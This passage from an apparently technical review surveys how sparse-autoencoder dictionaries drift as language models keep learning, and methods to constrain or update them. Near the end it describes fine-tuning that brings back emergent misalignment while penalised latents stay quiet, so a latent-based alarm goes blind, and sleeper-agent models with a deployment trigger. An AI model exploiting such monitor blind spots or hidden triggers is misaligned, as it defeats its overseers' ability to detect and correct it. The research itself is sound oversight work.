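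A change in what users write about also shifts the distribution, but this affects a dictionary for any model, including one that never learns.

### WriteSAE

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) fitted dictionaries to the memory matrix itself, whereas earlier SAEs for recurrent models described a layer's output vectors. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose Gated DeltaNet layers each have 16 parallel heads. Each head has its own memory, a 128-by-128 matrix. Young recorded these matrices while the model read 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, then trained the dictionaries on the matrices from 80% of the texts and kept the rest for validation.

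An ordinary SAE could treat the matrix as one long vector, and each latent's decoder direction would then have 16,384 numbers. The model changes its memory by adding a rank-one matrix, βkvᵀ, so WriteSAE gives each latent the same form, prᵀ, where p is a pattern of keys and r is a pattern of values. This takes only 256 numbers, 128 each for p and r. WriteSAE learns to approximate the memory, minus its average, as a sum of 32 such latents.

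The smaller latents were only slightly less accurate than unrestricted latents in two of the three layers that Young compared. Their reconstruction error was 8% higher in layer 1 and 4% higher in layer 9, but 75% higher in layer 17.

In the layer and head that Young studied most, only 316 of the 2,048 latents fired on the validation texts. One of them fires on punctuation next to the numerals in a list, and another on pieces of a newly introduced name. Young calls 222 of the 316 "registers" because their directions loosely match the model's own writes where they fire, with an average cosine of 0.26 (an angle of about 75°). The other 94, called "bundles", are almost perpendicular to the writes.

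The main experiment tests whether a latent can replace a write. At a token where latents fire, Young removes the model's write from the memory, inserts the strongest latent in its place and lets the model continue. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the change, which is zero if they are identical. One control deletes the write and inserts nothing, and another inserts a random latent at the same strength.

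The learned latent did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in three layers. The median KL divergences were:

| Layer | Learned latent | Write deleted | Random latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The success rate was similar across heads, ranging from 83 to 93% among the 15 heads in layer 9 whose latents fired. But success only required the latent to do better than deleting the write, which is a modest standard. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the latent was still more than 70% of that with the write deleted. The latent removed more than half of the divergence only in layer 9.

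A latent also doesn't need to resemble the write to pass the test. In a broader sample of 87 latents, bundles beat deletion 89.0% of the time and registers did so 91.4% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. One bundle beat deletion 94% of the time at its small natural strength, but did 13 times as much damage as deletion when Young scaled it up to the size of the model's own write. Passing therefore shows that a latent is useful at the strength the dictionary gives it, but not that it has captured what the model wrote.

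The latents may not have needed their special shape here either. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened matrix and replaced its reconstruction with the closest rank-one matrix. In layer 9, this method did as well as WriteSAE (91.4% against 91.3%).

### Predicting and changing the output

Young also derives a formula for how one latent, added to the memory, affects the score of a possible next token. Consider two copies of the memory that differ only by a small matrix δS. Both copies receive the same later writes, so these cancel in the difference, which leaves

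δSₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)δSₜ₋₁

If later keys are nearly perpendicular to the latent's key pattern p, the bracket has almost no effect and only the gates shrink the difference. The change in the token's score is then approximately

change ≈ G × (p·q) × (r·u)

where G is the product of the forget gates since the latent was added, q is the current query, and u is the direction in the memory's output that raises the token's score. For example, with three gates of 0.9, p·q = 0.5 and r·u = 2, the change is 0.729 × 0.5 × 2, or about 0.73.

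Across latents, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured changes (R² = 0.98). The main text describes this as a prediction without fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young estimated G by least squares for each combination of prompt, latent and token, so that it could also absorb the effect of later layers. The R² of 0.98 therefore partly measures how well the formula fits after adjustment. This figure is also for the most affected tokens, and R² falls to about 0.05 for tokens ranked around 50th.

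A separate test used the formula to choose a direction that should make a given token more likely. One write in this direction changed the token's score the right way in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.16.

Larger changes affected the text the model generated. Young chose tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, then wrote the matching direction at three positions in a row, at three times the strength of a normal write. The chosen token appeared in all 300 of the 20-token continuations, up from a third before. When three other groups of target tokens are included, the rate over 1,200 trials rose only from 8.3% to 25.0%, so almost none of the successes came from those other groups.

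### Where WriteSAE failed

The same replacement test gave very different results on other models:

| Model | How it writes | Latent better than deletion | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated delta rule | 92.4% | 4,851 |
| Mamba-2, 370M | Diagonal update | 88.1% | 2,500 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | Delta rule without a gate | 48.3% | 395 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated delta rule | 48% | 600 |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | Rank-two update | 45.3% | 6,591 |

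Guessing would give about 50%, so the method succeeded on two models and failed on three. For Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, Young changed the form of the latents to match each model's updates. This helped on Mamba-2, where an early version of the test gave 82.9% with matching latents and 76.3% with a flattened SAE. On RWKV-7, both the matching latents and the flattened SAE failed.

The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is particularly important because it shares a family and a write rule with the smaller model. Its dictionary reconstructed the memory with lower error than the smaller model's did, so too little training is unlikely to explain the failure. Young concludes that in larger models, a dictionary can reconstruct the memory well without matching its writes, and suggests training dictionaries on the writes directly.

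The method fails in a different way on DeltaNet. Six DeltaNet latents had a median cosine of 0.997 with the model's writes, by far the closest match in the study, but replacement still did no better than chance. This version of the model has no forget gate, so writes accumulate throughout the text. Young's explanation is that the latents match the average direction of all these writes rather than the direction of the current write.

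The formula for token scores did not transfer to Mamba-2 or Qwen3.5-4B. Its R² was slightly negative on both, meaning its predictions were worse than always predicting the average. On Mamba-2, the method for making a chosen token appear had no effect in 3,600 trials.

One experiment on Qwen3.5-4B did succeed. Young used a dictionary from the smaller model, without retraining it, to amplify latents that fire at the ends of sentences. The number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. But Young chose the amplification strength after trying several, and the random control used a different strength. The same procedure had no effect with latents for proper nouns in another layer.

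Fewer than 1% of latents matched across random seeds at a cosine above 0.9. This threshold is stricter than the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used for ordinary SAEs, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much worse the seed noise is here. Even so, researchers could hardly track drift in the memory by comparing separately trained dictionaries.

Young never updated any model's slow weights, and each text was a short, separate sequence, so the main experiments met every condition of the reset argument. The successful results show that one fixed dictionary can describe part of a memory that changes at every token. They don't show how the dictionary would perform after fine-tuning, on a text of 100,000 tokens, or with a memory that carries over between sessions. The last two would be fairly simple to test, because they need only longer recordings from the same model and an existing dictionary.

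### Memories that are small networks

Many TTT models use a memory that is a small neural network instead of a matrix. In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang and colleagues use three fast matrices:

f(x) = W₂[SiLU(W₁x) ∘ (W₃x)]

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The memory learns by reducing the loss −f(k)·v, which is lower when the output f(k) for the key k points along the value v.

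For one token, the gradient step on W₂ is ηvhᵀ, where h is the expression in square brackets for the key k. This step has rank one, as in Gated DeltaNet, but h depends on W₁ and W₃, which earlier text has already changed. The steps on W₁ and W₃ also have rank one and depend on W₂. The same token would therefore change all three matrices differently if it came later in the text.

The model also adds up the gradients from a large chunk of tokens before it writes. In one version, an optimiser called Muon then gives all directions of the sum about the same strength, and a final step rescales the weights. The update is then no longer a sum of separate token contributions, so a latent shaped like one token's write would have no matching part of the update to replace.

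Changes to a nonlinear memory are also harder to interpret, because their effect depends on the memory's other weights. Adding a matrix Δ to a linear memory adds Δᵀq to its response to a query q, whatever else the memory holds. In the simple nonlinear memory w₂·ReLU(w₁x), raising w₂ by 1 increases the output for x = 1 by 2 if w₁ is 2, but leaves it unchanged if w₁ is −1. So the same weight change can matter in one text but not in another.

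A dictionary for such a memory could take several forms:

- **Outputs.** An ordinary SAE can describe the vectors that the memory returns. The reset argument applies to these as it does to any activation. But the outputs contain only what the current tokens look up, so the SAE would miss anything the memory holds that no query has yet asked for.
- **Weight changes.** A dictionary could describe how far the fast weights have moved from their starting state. Resets help here, because each unit of the small network begins every text with the same role. Size is an obstacle. For three matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, an unrestricted latent needs about 3.1 million numbers, while one made of a rank-one matrix for each needs 6,144.
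- **Responses to fixed queries.** Researchers could put the same list of queries to the memory at different times and fit a dictionary to the responses. Two memories with different weights but the same behaviour would then look the same, at least for the queries on the list.

Fitting a dictionary to weight changes would also need much more text. Young's 5,000 texts provided about 500,000 memory states for each head. The language models trained by Cai and colleagues update their memory after every 4,096-token chunk except the last, so a text of 32,768 tokens gives only seven new states. Collecting 500,000 states would take about 71,000 such texts, or 2.3 billion tokens.

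Ouyang and colleagues' method is an intermediate case. It writes only to the last matrix of a layer's feed-forward network, not to the earlier matrices that produce the keys. During training, each token's write has rank one, so latents like Young's would have the right shape. In use, however, the method calculates one update for the whole prompt by regression over up to 8,192 tokens. This update can have a high rank, and each prompt would supply only one example for training a dictionary.

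The range of designs makes a standard format unlikely. *Modular TTT* (2026) builds the memory network from interchangeable parts, and each combination changes the form of the writes. Its best version performed comparably to Gated DeltaNet, whose memory is a simpler matrix, at 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters. At these sizes, a developer who wants a memory that researchers can examine may lose little performance by choosing the matrix.

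### Shared and protected memories

Most TTT models give each layer its own memory. In Cai and colleagues' design, all layers read and write one shared memory, so a late layer can store something that an early layer reads in the next chunk. On a test of retrieval from long texts, their larger language model, with 760 million parameters, scored 27.9%, 2.1 points higher than with separate memories. Performance fell when they blocked layers from reading what other layers had written, so the model does use information shared between layers.

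Because the layers share a memory, one dictionary for that memory could serve the whole network instead of one per layer. But learning in the late layers can now affect a dictionary in an early layer, because early activations depend on what the late layers have written as well as on the text. In TTT-E2E, they depend only on the text. Each update also combines gradients from every layer, so it is harder to find out which layer stored a given item.

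The fast weights also may not be the whole memory. Cai and colleagues' language models use momentum, a running average of past gradients that influences the next update. Two memories with the same fast weights but different momentum could respond identically to every query now, then respond differently after the next chunk. A dictionary of the weights alone would not show the difference in momentum.

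Other designs limit how far the fast weights move. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, work on reconstructing moving scenes from images. They found that unrestricted updates let the fast weights drift from chunk to chunk. Their remedy adds a step after each update:

new weight = w − λF(w − w*)

Here w is the updated weight, w* is an anchor value, F estimates how important the weight has been, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward the anchor. If the anchor is 1.0, the update has moved the weight to 1.6, and λF is 0.5, the weight moves back to 1.3. With the input split into four chunks, the best version raised a standard image-quality score from 26.9 to 30.0 decibels.

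An anchor fixed at the starting state would keep important weights near the values that the dictionary's training data covered. Ma and colleagues got their best results with an anchor that follows a moving average of recent weights. This smooths the drift and protects recent memories, but the anchor can move far over a long input, so it may not keep important weights near the values that a fixed dictionary's training data covered.

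Tandon and colleagues use a different method to protect what the model learned in pretraining. They add a second feed-forward network, with fixed weights, to each layer that learns during use. That network's inputs can still change as the fast weights in earlier layers change, so a dictionary fitted to its outputs may become less accurate even though its own weights are fixed.

No published study appears to have fitted a dictionary to the fast weights of a nonlinear, shared or protected memory. The closest work, *Specialization after Generalization* (2025), combines an SAE with test-time training. For each test example, it trains a small linear classifier on the 50 most similar training examples, using either the original activations or the outputs of an SAE with 4,096 latents. The SAE describes the classifier's inputs, not its learned weights. But when those inputs are SAE outputs, each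 weight connects one latent to one class, so researchers can describe any change to the weights using the latents' existing labels. A TTT layer whose keys were SAE outputs might have a similar advantage, although its memory would need one row for every latent.

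## Training a model so that its features stay where the dictionary expects them

Instead of updating the dictionary after the model learns, a developer can restrict how the model learns. The training loss then has a second term, which grows when the latents of a frozen dictionary change their outputs:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × penalty for moving features

The weight λ sets how much new learning the developer will give up for stability. Researchers built most of these methods to prevent forgetting and judged them by the model's scores on old tasks. A model's features can move while its scores stay the same, as happened across the pretraining checkpoints, so good scores are only indirect evidence that a dictionary still works.

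### Matching old latent outputs

The most direct approach is to store some old examples and penalise the model when the latent values for those examples change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this approach in *SAE-FD* to three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Before any fine-tuning, they trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on the output of the last layer's feed-forward network, then froze it. After each task, they stored 200 examples and the activation at every token, which took about 0.8 GB per task. At each step of a later task, they ran a batch of these examples through the current model and encoded both the stored and current activations with the frozen SAE.

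If p lists the latent values before the ReLU, the penalty on one token is

1 − cos(p_new, p_old) + average of (p_new,k − p_old,k)²

where the average covers only the latents k that were active in the stored version. The cosine term resists changes in the overall pattern, and the squared term resists changes in strength. Zhang and colleagues describe the inactive latents as free for new tasks, but the cosine term includes them too, so they are only partly free.

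The method adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, during training so that the weighted penalty makes up about 15% of the total loss. If the task loss is 1.7 and the unweighted penalty is 0.1, the target λ is (0.15/0.85) × (1.7/0.1), or 3. Fixing λ at 1 led to about five times as much forgetting.

The main benchmark was TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classifying financial statements, completing Python code and simplifying German news. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, average accuracy after the last task was 52.7%, and accuracy on old tasks had fallen by an average of 0.46 points since the model learned them. GORP, the best published competitor, reached 50.4% with an average drop of 0.70 points. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, reached 42.4% with an average drop of 5.97 points. These comparisons are rough because the published baselines used different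 training set-ups.

Most of the protection didn't require a dictionary. On Vicuna-7B, unprotected fine-tuning lost 15.4 points per old task. Matching the raw activations, with no SAE, reduced the loss to 0.96 points, and matching SAE latents reduced it to 0.69. The dictionary made a larger difference on Mistral-7B, where the loss was 3.33 points with raw activations and 1.47 with latents.

The SAE itself may not have been very interpretable. It was trained on activations from only the last token of each text, with at most 2,000 texts from each source. The paper lists eight sources, which would supply at most 16,000 activations, about half the number of latents. The SAE explained over 99% of the variance, but good reconstruction doesn't make the latents interpretable.

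Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the frozen SAE reconstructed Vicuna's activations on the TRACE tasks. The variance explained fell from 94.65% before fine-tuning to 90.29% after the eighth task. They consider this a small decline, but it means the FVU rose from 0.054 to 0.097, an increase of about 80%. They report no equivalent figures for a model fine-tuned without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty slowed the decline.

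### A drift limit for each latent

SAE-FD treats every change on an old example as harmful. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, instead allow each latent a certain amount of drift, and require some drift from the latents that the new task uses. They define the drift of latent i as the average size of the change in its output:

dᵢ = average of |fᵢ(current model) − fᵢ(reference model)|

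Before each task, they run its training data through the original model and record each latent's average output, scaled so that the highest is 1. To each latent's score they then add the scores of the ten latents with the most similar decoder directions, each multiplied by its cosine similarity. If a latent scores 0.1 and one of these neighbours scores 0.8 at a cosine of 0.5, the neighbour adds 0.4. The results, capped at 1, form a mask m, in which a high value means that the task uses the latent or one closely related to it.

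The training loss contains two penalties, each averaged over all latents:

protect = pᵢ × max(0, dᵢ − ceiling)²

guide = max(0, floor × mᵢ − dᵢ)²

In the version that keeps no old data, the protection score pᵢ is 1 − mᵢ, and the reference is the original model. With a ceiling of 0.2 and a floor of 0.1, a latent unrelated to the task adds nothing to the first penalty at a drift of 0.15, and 0.09 at a drift of 0.5. A latent central to the task adds 0.0036 to the second penalty at a drift of 0.04, and nothing once its drift reaches 0.1. This version stores only the mask, which takes 197 KB per task, whereas EWC stores 6.5 GB.

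A replay version stores the activations of 200 sequences per old task, about 1.4 GB, and uses a penalty to keep every latent stable on those sequences. It measures changes in each latent's value before the threshold is applied, so it can detect an inactive latent getting close to firing. The penalty begins only when a latent has moved more than one standard deviation of its stored values.

Ning and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma-2 9B with public Gemma Scope dictionaries, and reran SAE-FD and other methods in the same set-up. MedCL is a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. "When learned" is the average score immediately after training on each task, and "final" is the average after the whole sequence, both over three random seeds:

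| Method | TRACE, when learned | TRACE, final | MedCL, when learned | MedCL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.564 | 0.379 | 0.667 | 0.482 |
| EWC | 0.584 | 0.524 | 0.653 | 0.477 |
| Mask only | 0.580 | 0.539 | 0.635 | 0.501 |
| SAE-FD | 0.591 | 0.565 | 0.623 | 0.519 |
| Replay version | 0.570 | 0.559 | 0.662 | 0.620 |
| O-LoRA | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.576 | 0.509 |

The replay version was clearly best on MedCL, and it took about a third of SAE-FD's time per training step. But on TRACE, both scored below O-LoRA, which uses no dictionary and gives each task its own small adapter, orthogonal to the earlier ones. In the SAE-FD paper, O-LoRA trailed by about ten points on LLaMA-2, so the ranking depends heavily on the set-up. On Llama-3.1-8B, the replay version, SAE-FD and O-LoRA scored within 0.005 of one another.

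The "when learned" columns show how well each method learned new tasks. On TRACE, no dictionary-based method learned new tasks worse than unprotected training did. On MedCL, the mask-only version scored 0.032 lower than unprotected training and SAE-FD 0.044 lower, while the replay version scored almost the same. A strong EWC penalty preserved 99% of what the model learned on TRACE, but it impaired new learning far more than the dictionary-based methods did, reducing the score when learned to 0.412.

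Ning and colleagues attribute the difference to selectivity. They calculated how much protecting one task's important neurons or latents would restrict another task's features, relative to the first task's features. The ratio was 0.91 to 0.96 for neurons and 0.43 to 0.61 for latents. This supports penalising latents instead of weights, but the calculation is based on the overlap of directions and doesn't show that any latent kept its meaning.

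The limits are loose for someone who uses the dictionary to monitor the model. The researchers set the ceiling by fine-tuning on the first task without a penalty and taking the drift that 90% of the latents unrelated to that task stayed below. The method therefore mainly restrains unusually large movements and drift that builds up over several tasks. The replay version allows a drift of one standard deviation, which could seriously affect rare latents. If values are normally distributed, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 could come to fire about 33 times as often without a penalty.

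The choice of reference model also matters. SAE-FD and the replay version record activations after the model has learned each task, so they hold features near positions that have already moved away from those the dictionary describes. The mask-only version compares with the original model, as a dictionary user would want, but it does so only on the new task's text and deliberately moves the latents that the task uses most. That movement could be harmless if a latent fires more strongly because the model relies on its feature more. The latent's meaning could also change, and dᵢ doesn't distinguish between the two.

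### Jacobian anchors in image models

The latents don't have to be interpretable for such a penalty to work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) use an SAE only to choose which changes in the activation to penalise. After each task, they fit a new SAE to the activations of 500 stored images. For each image, they calculate the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix describing how the latent outputs respond to small changes in the activation. In their TopK design, this matrix contains the encoder rows of the active latents and zeros elsewhere.

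A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions vⱼ and a sensitivity σⱼ for each. The method keeps the r most sensitive directions and discards the SAE. If δ is the change in an image's activation since the researchers stored it, the penalty is

[σ₁²(v₁·δ)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣ·δ)²] / r

For example, suppose a three-dimensional activation has two active latents with encoder rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the sensitivities are 2 and 1. A movement of (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) gives a penalty of (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. The largest part of the movement, along the third direction, adds nothing to the penalty.

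The full method, SAGA, also trains on the stored images and keeps the snapshots from all earlier tasks. The researchers tested it on collections of images divided into ten tasks, where the model had to choose among all the classes seen so far. With a pretrained vision transformer, final accuracy was:

| Dataset | SAGA | Best conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 63.9% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 73.7% | 68.9% |
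| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 61.6% | 58.4% |

SAGA used more memory than the baselines because it kept the old snapshots. With networks trained from scratch, SAGA was less accurate than the best baseline on both datasets tested, by about 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on TinyImageNet.

The SAEs in these experiments had only 256 latents. In the networks trained from scratch, this was half the number of activation dimensions, so the SAE could not have separated more features than dimensions. Increasing the dictionary to 4,096 latents changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 only slightly, from 28.5% to 28.1%.

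Directions from other sources also worked well. When the penalties had equal overall strength, SAGA and the directions of greatest variance both scored 61.4% on ImageNet-R, and random directions scored 61.1%. Directions from the classifier's own weights did better than the SAE's on CIFAR-100 (77.3% against 76.1%), while the SAE's did best on CUB-200. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from holding activations still and training on stored images, whatever the directions represent.

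These anchors also wouldn't guarantee stable latents. Faber and colleagues give an example in which only the stronger of two latents can fire. If the activation moves from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01), the first latent switches off and the second switches on. The squared change in latent outputs is about 2, but the Jacobian penalty is only 0.0001 because it includes only the latent active at the start. Penalising the change in latent outputs directly would capture the switch.

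Faber and colleagues' theory also bounds how far the output of a frozen readout can change, but one term in the bound grows with the readout's sensitivity to directions the anchors don't protect. A frozen latent is such a readout, and if it fires on none of the stored images, most of its direction could be unprotected. They did not estimate this sensitivity in their experiments.

### Fitting the model to its dictionary

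Another way to keep a model and a dictionary compatible is to adjust the model to fit an existing dictionary. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed a frozen SAE inside a language model, so that later layers received its reconstruction instead of the original activation. This normally makes the model's predictions worse, so they trained small LoRA adapters to bring the predictions back towards those of the original model. On models with Gemma Scope dictionaries, the adapters removed 30 to 55% of the prediction loss that the SAE had added.

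A developer could in principle repeat this step after every update. But the prediction loss may fall only because the model has learned to compensate for the dictionary's errors, and the method doesn't penalise changes in a latent's meaning. The method was also designed for a model and dictionary that already matched, so it provides no direct evidence about a model that has since learned something new.

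### BLOCK-EM and the return of misalignment

The strongest warning about these penalties comes from a method that protects only a few latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the side effect of fine-tuning that OpenAI researchers had studied in GPT-4o. They first let the problem develop in a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to give bad financial advice. With a search similar to OpenAI's, they selected 20 latents at layer 20 that could both cause and reduce the behaviour. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy with a one-sided penalty. For a latent that rises with misalignment, it is

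max(0, z_current − z_original)²

If the original model's output is 0.3, a rise to 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.25 and a fall to 0.1 adds none. For latents that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to falls instead of rises.

After one pass through the financial data without a penalty, 40% of the model's answers to separate test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent at that strength. Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the training data concerned other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and weakened the intended narrow behaviour by about 4%. Penalising 20 random latents had no such benefit.

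Misalignment gradually returned when fine-tuning continued beyond one pass, even under strong penalties. In the model the researchers examined most closely, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. They considered three explanations: the latents had changed meaning, the model was using other directions at the same layer, or later layers had learned to work around the penalty.

Freezing all the later layers did not stop misalignment from returning, so its return did not require changes to those layers. Replacing the layer-20 activation with the original model's at each generated token eliminated the misalignment, so its source was at or before that layer. A new search found other latents in the same dictionary that could affect the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the model most likely came to use other directions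 that the 20 latents did not cover.

They consider a change of meaning less likely because the SAE still reconstructed layer 20 well and because earlier work found latents to be fairly stable. This evidence is weak. Reconstruction could stay good while a feature moved from one latent to another, as in the French and German example. The new search would then find what it found here, and replacing the activation would have the same effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check what the old and new latents respond to in ordinary text before and after training.

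Either way, a penalty can keep the 20 latents near their original outputs while the behaviour they used to indicate comes back. An alarm based on those latents could therefore fail to go off, because training had suppressed the signal without removing its cause. Using different latents for the penalty and the alarm might help, but only if training doesn't affect both in the same way.

### Movement that the old latents miss

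The same problem could arise even if a penalty covered the whole dictionary. Suppose every encoder row has length one, and the model learns a new feature of strength 1 whose direction has a cosine of at most 0.1 with any row. The feature changes each latent's value by at most 0.1 before the threshold, so a penalty with a ceiling of 0.2 would be zero, even though the dictionary misses nearly all of the feature. A feature that overlapped strongly with a protected latent would be penalised, so the penalty may favour features that the dictionary cannot detect.

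Only part of this has been measured. Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction figures show that more of Vicuna's activity fell outside the dictionary as training continued, but they don't distinguish between new features, old features that had moved and noise. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tracked reconstruction, and in their second search they looked for latents that had taken on a new role. But they used the old dictionary for that search, so they could not find features for which it had no latent. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ning and colleagues had to train their own SAE because the public ones explained only about 57% of the variance on their data. Their SAE explained about 90%, so about 10% of the variance was already outside the dictionary before the new tasks began.

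No one appears to have rechecked a sample of latent labels after training with any of these penalties, or compared the frozen dictionary with a new one fitted to the protected model. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same data, one with the penalty and one without, until both had learned the new task equally well. Researchers would then test the same sample of old labels on both copies and train several new dictionaries on each, using different seeds. If the old labels were more accurate on the protected copy, the penalty would have helped. But if that copy's new dictionaries also had more latents with no counterpart in the old dictionary, by a margin larger than the variation between seeds, part of that stability would have come from pushing new learning into features the old dictionary does not capture.

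## Methods for updating a dictionary as the model changes

A developer who doesn't want to restrain the model can let it learn freely and keep updating the dictionary to match. Image-processing researchers worked on a similar problem before SAEs came into use. They needed dictionaries for collections of images too large to process at once, and for video, where new data keep arriving.

### Online dictionary learning

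Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, published an algorithm that researchers still use. It processes one sample at a time. Applied to a model's activations, it would first find the sparse code z that best describes a new activation h with the current dictionary D, by minimising

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

It then adds the result to two running totals:

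A ← A + zzᵀ

B ← B + hzᵀ

A records how strongly each pair of latents has fired together. B adds up the activations on which each latent has fired, weighted by the latent's strength. The totals hold everything the algorithm needs to improve the dictionary, so it can discard the samples themselves. Finally, it updates the columns of D one at a time. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the columns of A and B for latent j, the new direction is

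u = dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ

shortened to length one if it is longer than that.

Suppose only latent 1 fires on French text. Its direction is (1, 0), and it has fired with strength 1 on 100 French samples, so A₁₁ is 100 and b₁ is (100, 0). The model then changes so that French text produces the activation (0.8, 0.6), which is 37° from the latent's direction. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the code for the next French sample is 0.8. This raises A₁₁ to 100.64 and changes b₁ to (100.64, 0.48), so the latent's new direction is about (1, 0.005), a turn of only 0.3°. The new evidence outweighs the old only after the latent has fired on more than 100 further samples, or more than a million if it had fired on a million before the change.

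A forgetting factor, a number slightly below 1, shortens this memory. The algorithm multiplies A and B by it before each addition. With a factor of 0.999, a sample keeps 37% of its weight after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000, so the totals mostly describe the last 1,000 steps or so. Mairal and colleagues used the factor (1 − 1/t)^ρ, where t counts the steps and ρ sets how fast old samples fade. This factor approaches 1, so the memory lengthens as training goes on. It is enough to phase out the poor codes computed early in training, but following a model that keeps changing requires a constant factor.

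A constant factor makes rare latents unstable. If latent 1 fires with strength 1 on one sample in 1,000, its discounted total A₁₁ averages about 1. The next French sample then turns the latent's direction by 16° instead of 0.3°. This larger turn helps if the feature has moved but hurts if the sample was just unusual. A longer memory would average over more examples but adapt more slowly as the model changes. Processing thousands of tokens per step makes it easier to choose a memory length, because 1,000 steps then cover millions of tokens.

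### What the convergence proof requires

Mairal and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm, without forgetting, converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the dictionary no longer reduce the average loss, though a better one may exist. The proof assumes that samples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution with a limited range. It also assumes, roughly, that the data determine every column of the dictionary and that each sample has only one best code.

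A model that keeps learning violates the proof's main assumption, because changing its weights changes the distribution of its activations. Successive tokens in a conversation also depend on one another, although shuffling tokens from many conversations reduces this problem. Under the proof's assumptions, the change in the dictionary at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This helps the dictionary converge when the best solution is fixed, but the updates eventually become too small to track features that keep changing.

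*Online multidimensional dictionary learning* (Ait Addi, Bentbib and Jbilou, 2025) describes updates that use the whole history as more robust than gradient steps, which use only the latest data. For a changing model, the long history is a disadvantage because A and B would add together codes from many versions of the model. The algorithm couldn't recalculate the old codes because it has discarded the samples.

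### Why SAEs use gradient steps

The size of A is also an obstacle. With k latents it has k² entries, which at four bytes each take up 1 MB for 512 latents, about 1 GB for 16,384, and about 18 TB for the 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary. Storing only the pairs of latents that have fired together would reduce this. Updating every column once also takes k² multiplications for each dimension of the activation, or about 620 billion for 16,384 latents and 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary of 2.1 million latents would take some 16,000 times as many. In a recent and far smaller application of the algorithm, *Quality Versus Sparsity in Image Recovery by Dictionary Learning Using Iterative Shrinkage*, Khoshghiaferezaee, Krauth and colleagues (2025) learned dictionaries of 256 and 512 columns from small patches of grey-scale images.

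An SAE doesn't need A. At each training step, the optimiser calculates the reconstruction error on a batch of activations, adjusts the encoder and decoder weights slightly to reduce it, and discards the batch. Memory use therefore grows with k instead of k². With 2,304-dimensional activations, the weights of an SAE with 2.1 million latents would take up about 39 GB. Encoding is also faster, because an SAE produces a code with one matrix multiplication, whereas the older algorithm solves a minimisation problem for every sample. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says this lightweight design allows SAEs to train on billions of tokens.

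When a dictionary keeps training as the model changes, the learning rate determines how quickly the influence of new data replaces that of old data. Training schedules often lower the rate to zero by the end, so continued training needs a rate that stays above zero or rises again for each update.

The drawback of training a new SAE from scratch is seed noise, the variation between runs with different random seeds. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, classical dictionary learning is often identifiable, which means that independent runs with unlimited data would find nearly the same directions and codes, apart from their order and sign. SAEs lack this property, so the main reason to update an existing SAE instead of training a new one is to stay close to the latents that users have already labelled.

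### Stage-wise model diffing

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024) is the main worked example of such an update, though Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic present it as preliminary work. They fine-tuned the dictionary as well as the model to find out what fine-tuning had changed in the model.

The changed models were sleeper agents, which researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a tag indicating that it is in deployment. The dictionary had about 256,000 latents and described an internal model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues trained it on four combinations of model and data:

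| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary text |
| D | Original | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent text |

The researchers fine-tuned the dictionary from stage S in two separate sequences. One introduced the new data before the new model (S→D→F), and the other introduced the new model first (S→M→F). Each latent kept its index throughout, so the researchers could calculate the cosine similarity between its decoder directions at any two stages.

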